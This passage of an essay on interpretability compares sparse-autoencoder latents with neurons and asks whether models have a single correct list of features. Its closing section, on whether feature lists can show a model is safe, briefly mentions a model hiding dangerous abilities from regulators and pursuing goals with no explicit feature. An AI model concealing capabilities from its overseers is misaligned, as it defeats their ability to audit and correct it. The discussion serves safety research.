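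Feature splitting can also cause the test to miss relevant latents. If two latents carry almost the same information about sentiment, neither adds much once the other is known, and the test may reject both. The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero, while SAE latents are often exactly zero. The method is a sensible guard against chance findings in one task, but it can't tell which latents in a dictionary are features of the model and which are products of the analysis.

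### Going back to neurons

One clear advantage of neurons over latents is that the analyst doesn't choose them. The model applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes are part of how it computes. For example, if two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns these into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead, so a network that applied ReLU along the rotated axes would be a different network. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity to single out its axes.

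SAEs became popular because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate how well neurons and latents could be explained, on a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped find some of the original examples of neurons with unrelated functions.

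The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained version.

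For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata says that these percentages also depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single concept. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One analyst might say that it represents one concept with some related cases, and another might say that it represents three. The model determines the boundaries between neurons, but not how many concepts each neuron represents.

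In Cammarata's image experiments, which compared versions of the network that differed up to 300-fold in size, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for particular cars. This resembles how latents split as a dictionary grows. Here, though, the width is that of the network itself, so how broad or narrow its neurons are doesn't depend on the analyst's choices.

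*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Written descriptions of the neurons were enough to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, between passages that activate a neuron and random text. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

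The low number of important neurons may not hold for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with hundreds of thousands of parts per token is sparse only relative to the model's total number of neurons. For the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share was 12% when the test included a set of neurons that are active on every token, which the original test had left alone.

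Sparsity doesn't clearly favour SAEs over neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in feedforward layers are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace the parts of a model that cause a particular output.

Results for neurons, like those for latents, depend on the text that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text might fail on all of these. Other critics object to the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton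 of the Alignment Research Center thinks that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looks at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Whether it has one function or two depends on whether one classifies it by its inputs or by its output.

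In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less in the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against the idea that most neurons add a mix of unrelated meanings. They also found that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods can. For detecting harmful text, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

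A concept can still be spread across several neurons. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact. Someone looking for the model's representation of that fact would have to decide which neurons to group together, and the boundaries between neurons don't determine the grouping.

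## Is there a fact about which features a model has?

Which latents an SAE learns depends on its width, sparsity, design, training text and random seed. One might conclude that a model has no features of its own, only features relative to an analyst's choices. That argument has three steps:

1. Different choices give different lists of features for the same model.
2. Nothing in the model favours one of these lists over the others.
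3. If nothing in the model favours one list, none of them is the model's own list, so the model has features only relative to a choice.

The experiments on width, seeds and design establish step 1, and step 3 is close to a definition of "the model's own list". The argument therefore depends on step 2. Varying results alone don't support that step, since someone could read different dates from two blurry photographs of a coin that has only one date.

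Varying results are also compatible with four different conclusions:

| Conclusion | What it says about the model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | It has one correct list, which nobody has found | Two lists that stay equally good however much one learns about the model |
| Several grains | Broad and narrow features are both real | Evidence that the model uses features of only one grain |
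| Fixed subspaces | Some subspaces are determined, but not the directions within them | Evidence that the model treats certain directions in the subspace as special |
| No fact | No list or subspace is more correct than another | A list that explains the model better than a rival does, whatever the analyst's goals |

Only the last of these conclusions implies that a model has no features of its own. Different conclusions could be right about different parts of the same model.

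### Blue and red eggs and cubes

A toy example from discussions among interpretability researchers shows how several lists of features can describe the same network. The network classifies an image as a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. One layer represents the object's colour and shape, and the next layer uses both to produce the answer. Researchers examine the network on twenty images.

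Researchers could say that the layer has two features, colour and shape, or that it has four, one for each type of object. They could also list what it does with each of the twenty images. All three descriptions are accurate for those images, and each is useful. The two properties are like the variables in a computer program. The four types let a tester check one group of images at a time, as long as the network treats the images in each group alike. A list of single inputs suits facts that a model can only memorise, such as celebrities' birth dates.

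This seems to support step 2, but the lists differ in what they explain. Suppose that the layer adds a colour vector, $\mathbf{c}$ for blue or $-\mathbf{c}$ for red, to a shape vector, $\mathbf{s}$ for an egg or $-\mathbf{s}$ for a cube. Then the difference between a blue and a red object is the same for both shapes:

$$(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s}) - (-\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s}) \;=\; (\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{s}) - (-\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{s}) \;=\; 2\mathbf{c}$$

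This equality follows from the two-property list but would be a coincidence under the four-type list. The two-property list also predicts that adding $2\mathbf{c}$ to the activation for a red cube will make the network answer "blue cube".

Suppose the network also represents fur, which is more common on blue eggs, and translucence, which is more common in blue cubes. The four types may then no longer lie in one plane. If they don't, the equality fails, and the two properties miss information that the four types capture. Whether the equality holds is a measurable fact about the network, so it can be evidence for one list over another even if all the lists fit the same images.

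In a trained network, the equality would probably hold only approximately, and nothing in the network determines how large the discrepancy must be for the four types to count as separate features.

### The case for one correct list

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which can't be separated into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. On this view, SAEs disagree about a model's features because they are imperfect instruments. Peng and colleagues' atomic theory gives conditions under which the correct list of features would be unique.

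Research on very small networks offers some support. In networks trained to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face), researchers found that one layer seemed to multiply pairs of numbers. A later hypothesis was that such a layer uses the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

and approximates the squares with straight-line segments. Further work found that the layer actually approximates a trigonometric integral. The later account corrected the earlier one, which would make little sense if all accounts were equally good. But these networks learned a single mathematical task, and a language model may not contain anything so tidy.

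Realists in the philosophy of science often argue that the success of physics would be a miracle if unobservable things such as electrons didn't exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit them to explain what they observe. By the same reasoning, if strengthening an Arabic latent makes a model write Arabic, the latent probably corresponds to something in the model. This is a good reason to think that some features are real, but not that there is only one correct list of them, since interventions can succeed with both broad and narrow latents.

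Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that every trained network that generalises contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. It consists of the computations that the network performs on its learned representations. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer match the network's, so matching only the network's output isn't enough.

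This gives researchers a target inside the model, but faithfulness is defined by comparing whole activation vectors. A dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes and a dictionary with a latent for each combination can both reproduce every vector exactly. Both would be perfectly faithful, so researchers need another standard to decide which dictionary's parts are correct.

### Choosing a list because it is useful

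Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several widths and using whichever best suits the task, such as detecting a concept, removing knowledge or steering the model. They also call for other methods of finding canonical units, so their recommendation is practical advice that researchers can follow whether or not a correct list of features exists.

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete and universal list of what the model uses. In their view, discovering features means finding useful ways to divide activation space into categories that can be divided further. However, they attribute the differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds to the many local minima of the SAE's loss function. That is a property of the method, so their results are better evidence against trusting a single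 dictionary than against the existence of a correct one.

Another argument for pragmatism doesn't depend on the failures of SAEs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and also the result of a lower-level one, the opening and closing of ion channels. If neural networks are similar, feature splitting need not mean that anything has gone wrong. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

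The comparison works only if the levels fit together. A biologist can say which molecules make up a cell, but latents from a small SAE don't always divide neatly into latents from a larger one. Some merge, and absorption leaves gaps in others. A latent for words starting with S and a narrower latent for "short" could both be correct, but a broad latent that leaves out "short" misdescribes how the model represents that word. Pluralism can therefore explain why clean splitting is harmless, but absorption is still an error.

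If a decomposition helps people predict and control a model, pragmatism also leaves open what about the model makes the decomposition helpful.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) offers an answer to a similar question: do beliefs really exist, or are they just a convenient way to predict what people do? His main example is six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program drew the same alternating black and white squares in each picture, then added noise at one of five levels.

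One can describe such a picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or say "alternating squares" and list the exceptions. If the noise flips each dot independently, an efficient list of exceptions takes about this many bits:

| Share of dots flipped | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Dennett considers a pattern in an image real if it allows a shorter description than listing every dot, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. In his example of black squares with random noise added, mentioning the squares no longer makes the description shorter when the noise reaches 50%.

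By this standard, the same data can contain several patterns. One observer may prefer a simple description with many exceptions, another may prefer a more complicated one with fewer, and both can make successful predictions. Dennett accepts that they may sometimes disagree about a particular case and that no deeper fact settles who is right.

The latents for "the" fit this account well. A general latent for "the" in mathematical text gives a short, rough description of what the model does, and separate latents for its use in algebra and in machine learning give a longer, more precise one. Both descriptions capture real patterns, which explains why both help to predict the model's output. This is the strongest argument for the view that features exist at several levels of detail.

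However, Dennett's standard is lenient. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" would also shorten a description of the activations, so it is a real pattern in them, but the model doesn't seem to use that category. To identify features, one has to look for patterns in how the model uses its activations as well as in the activations themselves.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies Dennett's idea to grammar and argues that grammatical structure can be real without corresponding to a hard-coded circuit in a brain or a network. But it expresses doubt that interpretability research will cleanly identify which algorithms are real.

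### Can description length choose the size?

If compression makes a pattern real, perhaps the dictionary that compresses best is the right one. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, develop this idea using the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which favours the shortest adequate description of the data. Imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who already has the SAE's decoder. For each token, you send which latents are active and how strongly. With $L_0$ active latents out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, this takes at most about

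$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A wider dictionary often needs fewer active latents for the same error, but each one takes more bits to identify. An infinitely wide dictionary is therefore no longer the best.

A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength takes 1,405 bits to describe each token's activation vector, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 entries of the vector. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text. They report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the 7 bits per strength by $\log_2 D$, where $D$ is the number of dictionary entries, instead of adding the two. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and it loses some information that the other two keep.

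They then trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared those with about the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and very wide ones contained something close to whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description contained pen strokes that several digits share, which is an intuitive result that wasn't built into the method.

MDL also gives a rule for when a combination of features deserves its own latent. Suppose that A and B each appear on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can add a latent for "A and B" and use the original two only when A or B appears alone. Counting only the bits needed to say which latents are active, the costs per input are:

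| | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (together on 1% of inputs) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| A and B correlated (together on 8% of inputs) | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The extra latent always lowers L0, but it shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough.

The two dictionaries carry the same information, because each one's active latents determine the other's. A code that took account of relations between latents would therefore need equally many bits for both. The numbers of bits differ because Ayonrinde and colleagues encode each latent separately, which they justify by saying that people need to understand latents one at a time. The rule therefore partly reflects the needs of human readers. Ayonrinde and colleagues also discuss a code that sends "bird" only if "animal" is active. That code always needs fewer bits than using separate latents for birds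 and for other animals, so changing the code can change which dictionary needs fewer bits.

The analyst also has to decide how much reconstruction error is acceptable. Applying the formula to Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, again with 7 bits per strength, shows how much depends on this:

| Latents | Squared error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 904 |
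| 49,152 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

The wider SAEs have longer descriptions, so the best one is always the narrowest whose error is within the chosen limit. That is the SAE with 3,072 latents if the limit is 2, and the one with 49,152 if the limit is 1.25. Researchers would also vary the sparsity penalty in a full search, but they would still have to choose an error limit.

One could avoid setting a limit by also counting the bits needed to correct the errors. If the errors look like Gaussian noise spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, halving the squared error saves 384 bits. The SAE with 49,152 latents then has the lowest total, about 75 bits below the SAE with 768. But this calculation treats errors in every direction as equally important. If only half the dimensions mattered to the model, halving the squared error would save 192 bits, and the 768-latent SAE would have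 the lowest total.

MDL therefore can't determine a size without other choices, but it makes those choices more explicit. Some of them can depend on the model. For example, Ayonrinde and colleagues let the error limit apply to the loss in the model's predictions, so that errors that don't affect those predictions don't count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the general problem under the name Dmitry's Koan, the claim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. In an extended version, one must also choose how to measure precision.

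### When only the subspace is fixed

In the earlier example, a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle, and many sets of 12 latents fit that circle equally well. If the model uses every part of the circle in the same way, there is a fact about which plane contains the circle, but not about which 12 directions are the features. Similarly, the distances between towns are fixed, but a mapmaker can choose where to place the grid.

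A model that treats all directions in a plane alike would be the best case for facts about subspaces without facts about single directions. It would explain why individual latents fail to recur even though the subspace they span recurs, as seems to happen with some unstable latents in GPT-2. To test for this, one can rotate an activation in the plane at a constant speed and check whether the output changes at a steady rate, as it should if the model treats the directions alike.

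The weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B failed this kind of test, because the output changed mostly between days. The directions of the seven days therefore seem special, even though they lie in a ring. Facts about subspaces can't be the whole answer, and each concept has to be tested to see whether they are the only facts available. They are also less informative for larger subspaces, and an analyst learns very little from knowing that a feature lies somewhere in 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

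### Relative does not mean arbitrary

A model's features can be relative to an analysis and still be facts about the model. Solubility is similar. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, so its solubility is relative to a solvent, but it is still a fact about sugar because the chemist's choice of solvent doesn't change how sugar behaves in each one. In the case of features, some latents appear in nearly every TopK SAE that has 16,384 latents and was trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Stating this requires mentioning the analyst's choices, but it is still a fact about GPT-2, since few latents recur across SAEs trained on a copy with random weights.

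According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. Explanations also depend on the analyst's theory and goals, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear, and someone who chooses TopK or JumpReLU also assumes that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. An analyst who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more precise explanation than one who wants to steer it roughly.

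None of these choices is arbitrary if the analyst can give a reason for it, but there is no reason to prefer one random seed to another. So it matters much more if a claim about a model depends on the seed than if it depends on the dictionary size. A claim can reasonably depend on size if the analyst states this dependence and the size suits the purpose.

The choice of features may remain partly arbitrary even after researchers have made all the choices they can justify. In notes to the song lyric *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), Potts points out that zero reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity don't determine an SAE's features uniquely. For example, an L1 penalty can be the same whether one latent represents a concept at full strength or two identical latents each represent it at half strength. Extra conditions can guarantee uniqueness, but Potts considers them unlikely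 to hold in practice.

### Vehicles and contents

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "feature". Williams and colleagues point out that it can mean a part of the model, such as a direction, or what that part represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the part the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. Asking which features a model has can therefore mean asking what the model represents or which of its parts represent it.

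It can be clear what a model represents but not which parts of it are the vehicles, or the reverse. A model might definitely represent the time of year even if there is no fact about which directions in the plane are the vehicles. A neuron is a definite part of a model, but its content may be unclear. For example, the Llama neuron that adds "John" could represent the name itself, or it could represent both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel.

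Saying what a vehicle represents requires a theory of content, which explains what makes a representation about cats, for example, and not about dogs or cat-shaped things. In some theories, content depends on the inputs that activate a representation. In others, it depends on the behaviour the representation leads to, or on a match in structure, such as the one between the order of the months and their arrangement on a circle. SAE researchers usually describe a latent by the text that activates it most, which in effect assumes that inputs determine content. Two analysts could describe the same latent differently because they assume different theories, but this wouldn't show that there is no fact about what the model represents.

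Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose three tests, adapted from Harding's work, for whether an activation pattern represents a property. A pattern passes if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the input. To test for misrepresentation, researchers could transplant the pattern for "blue" into the activation for a red square and see whether the model treats the square as blue.

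These tests let researchers settle by experiment what features represent, but not how finely to divide them. "Blue", "square" and "blue square" could all pass. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, a 2026 philosophy paper, treats features as activation patterns that can be interpreted, which makes them depend on the interpreter by definition. A pattern that nobody could interpret wouldn't count as a feature, however much the model relied on it.

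### Smith's critique of the strong feature hypothesis

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions whether a list of features could describe a model completely. Smith considers the claim that models represent *some* things as directions well supported, but distinguishes it from the stronger claim that they represent *everything* this way. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction stands for a single concept that people can understand on its own. If all this is true, a long enough list of features would fully describe the model. Smith wasn't sure that many researchers believed the hypothesis, but thought that many research plans relied on it.

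One objection is that concepts have no natural size. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of breeds. Another is that a model may use variables that make sense only as part of a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. An analyst who looks only at the text that activates such a variable might never work out what it does.

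A latent's role can also depend on the task. Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, as in "the keys that the man lost". Some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but judging by the text that activated them most strongly, they seemed to represent something more specific. A single description of each latent would have missed one of these roles.

Smith's other main objection, which comes from Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program might look up a rule for how knights move, or it might have procedures that always produce legal knight moves. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many possible continuations favoured it. The program must represent its decision somewhere, but it may represent the reason only in the search as a whole.

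Explicit representations can't explain everything, because that would lead to an infinite regress. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by looking at a mental picture of the board. We still have to explain how the player chooses a move from that picture, and a second picture wouldn't help. At some point, the explanation has to include processes that produce the choice without consulting another representation.

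In a later review of the essay, Smith was more confident and said that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith also applied the regress directly to features. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith concluded that functions give representations their meaning, not the other way round.

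The regress is a strong objection to the idea that finding a feature explains how a model understands something. Finding an Arabic feature doesn't tell us how the model recognises Arabic, since the feature could simply detect Arabic letters or could depend on grammar. But the regress doesn't show that there is no correct list of features. A direction could be a real variable in the model even if the model needs other processes to compute and use it. A more modest hypothesis is that directions are the model's main internal format, whatever they mean. Smith's review accepts that this is easier to defend, but remains sceptical of it.

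In replies to comments, Smith says that a structure that clearly does something in the model but doesn't fit the definition of a feature would count against the hypothesis. The circular features that Engels and colleagues found count against the version in which every feature is a single direction. Allowing features to have several dimensions could save the hypothesis, but each such change makes it harder to test.

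If a representation gets its meaning from its function, the analyst has less freedom to decide what a latent means, because later layers determine what the latent does. But broad and narrow latents can both affect the output, so we can't choose between them by looking at function.

### Can a list of features show that a model is safe?

Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. Paulo and Belrose point out that this seems to assume a unique, objective decomposition that SAEs can find. The list doesn't have to be unique, since any complete list might be enough. But it would have to include everything relevant to safety in a form that a reader would recognise, which is difficult under each of the four conclusions.

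Even if there is one correct list of a model's features, researchers still need a way to tell when they have found all of them. Potts asks whether a concept that doesn't appear among an SAE's latents is missing from the model or only from the SAE. Training another SAE may reveal the concept, but if it doesn't, the model may still have it.

If features exist at several levels of detail, a dangerous property could be a combination of latents that look harmless separately. A dictionary with 100,000 latents has about 5 billion pairs, and far more combinations of three or more. If only a subspace is fixed, researchers would have to check all of it, because checking particular directions could miss harmful ones between them. If there is no fact about which features a model has, a list that contains nothing dangerous might only reflect how the analyst divided up the activations.

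Implicit knowledge is a problem under any of these conclusions. Smith notes that animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, though most have no explicit representation of that goal. A model could likewise pursue a goal through many separate habits, without any feature for the goal. Researchers with a complete list of features would not find the goal unless they also understood how the features work together.

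Some of the entries might also be impossible for people to understand. A longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses "alien concepts", which a model relies on but people can't grasp even with good explanations. It conjectures that few, if any, important concepts are alien, but leaves the arguments for and against to future work.

Even a clearly labelled entry may not settle whether a model is safe. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another keeps the home addresses of public figures private, and the third withholds a diagnosis of chest pain and directs the user to emergency care. The label "conceals information" would fit all three, but only the first is a reason for alarm. Deciding which concealment is harmful requires ethical judgement as well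 as a description of the model.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview, says that different teams mapped the same model differently, and that attempts to use the maps for work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. It also says that researchers have given up on finding one true technique.

Smith distinguishes between finding examples and giving guarantees. An SAE with an incomplete dictionary can reveal a worrying representation, and researchers can then test what that representation does, but the SAE can't show that no other worrying representation exists. Some safety tools don't need a dictionary. Smith suggests that a classifier trained to detect one kind of bad behaviour may work without a general account of how the model's internal states correspond to concepts. Researchers can test such a classifier on labelled examples, although it may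 miss kinds of bad behaviour that the examples don't cover.
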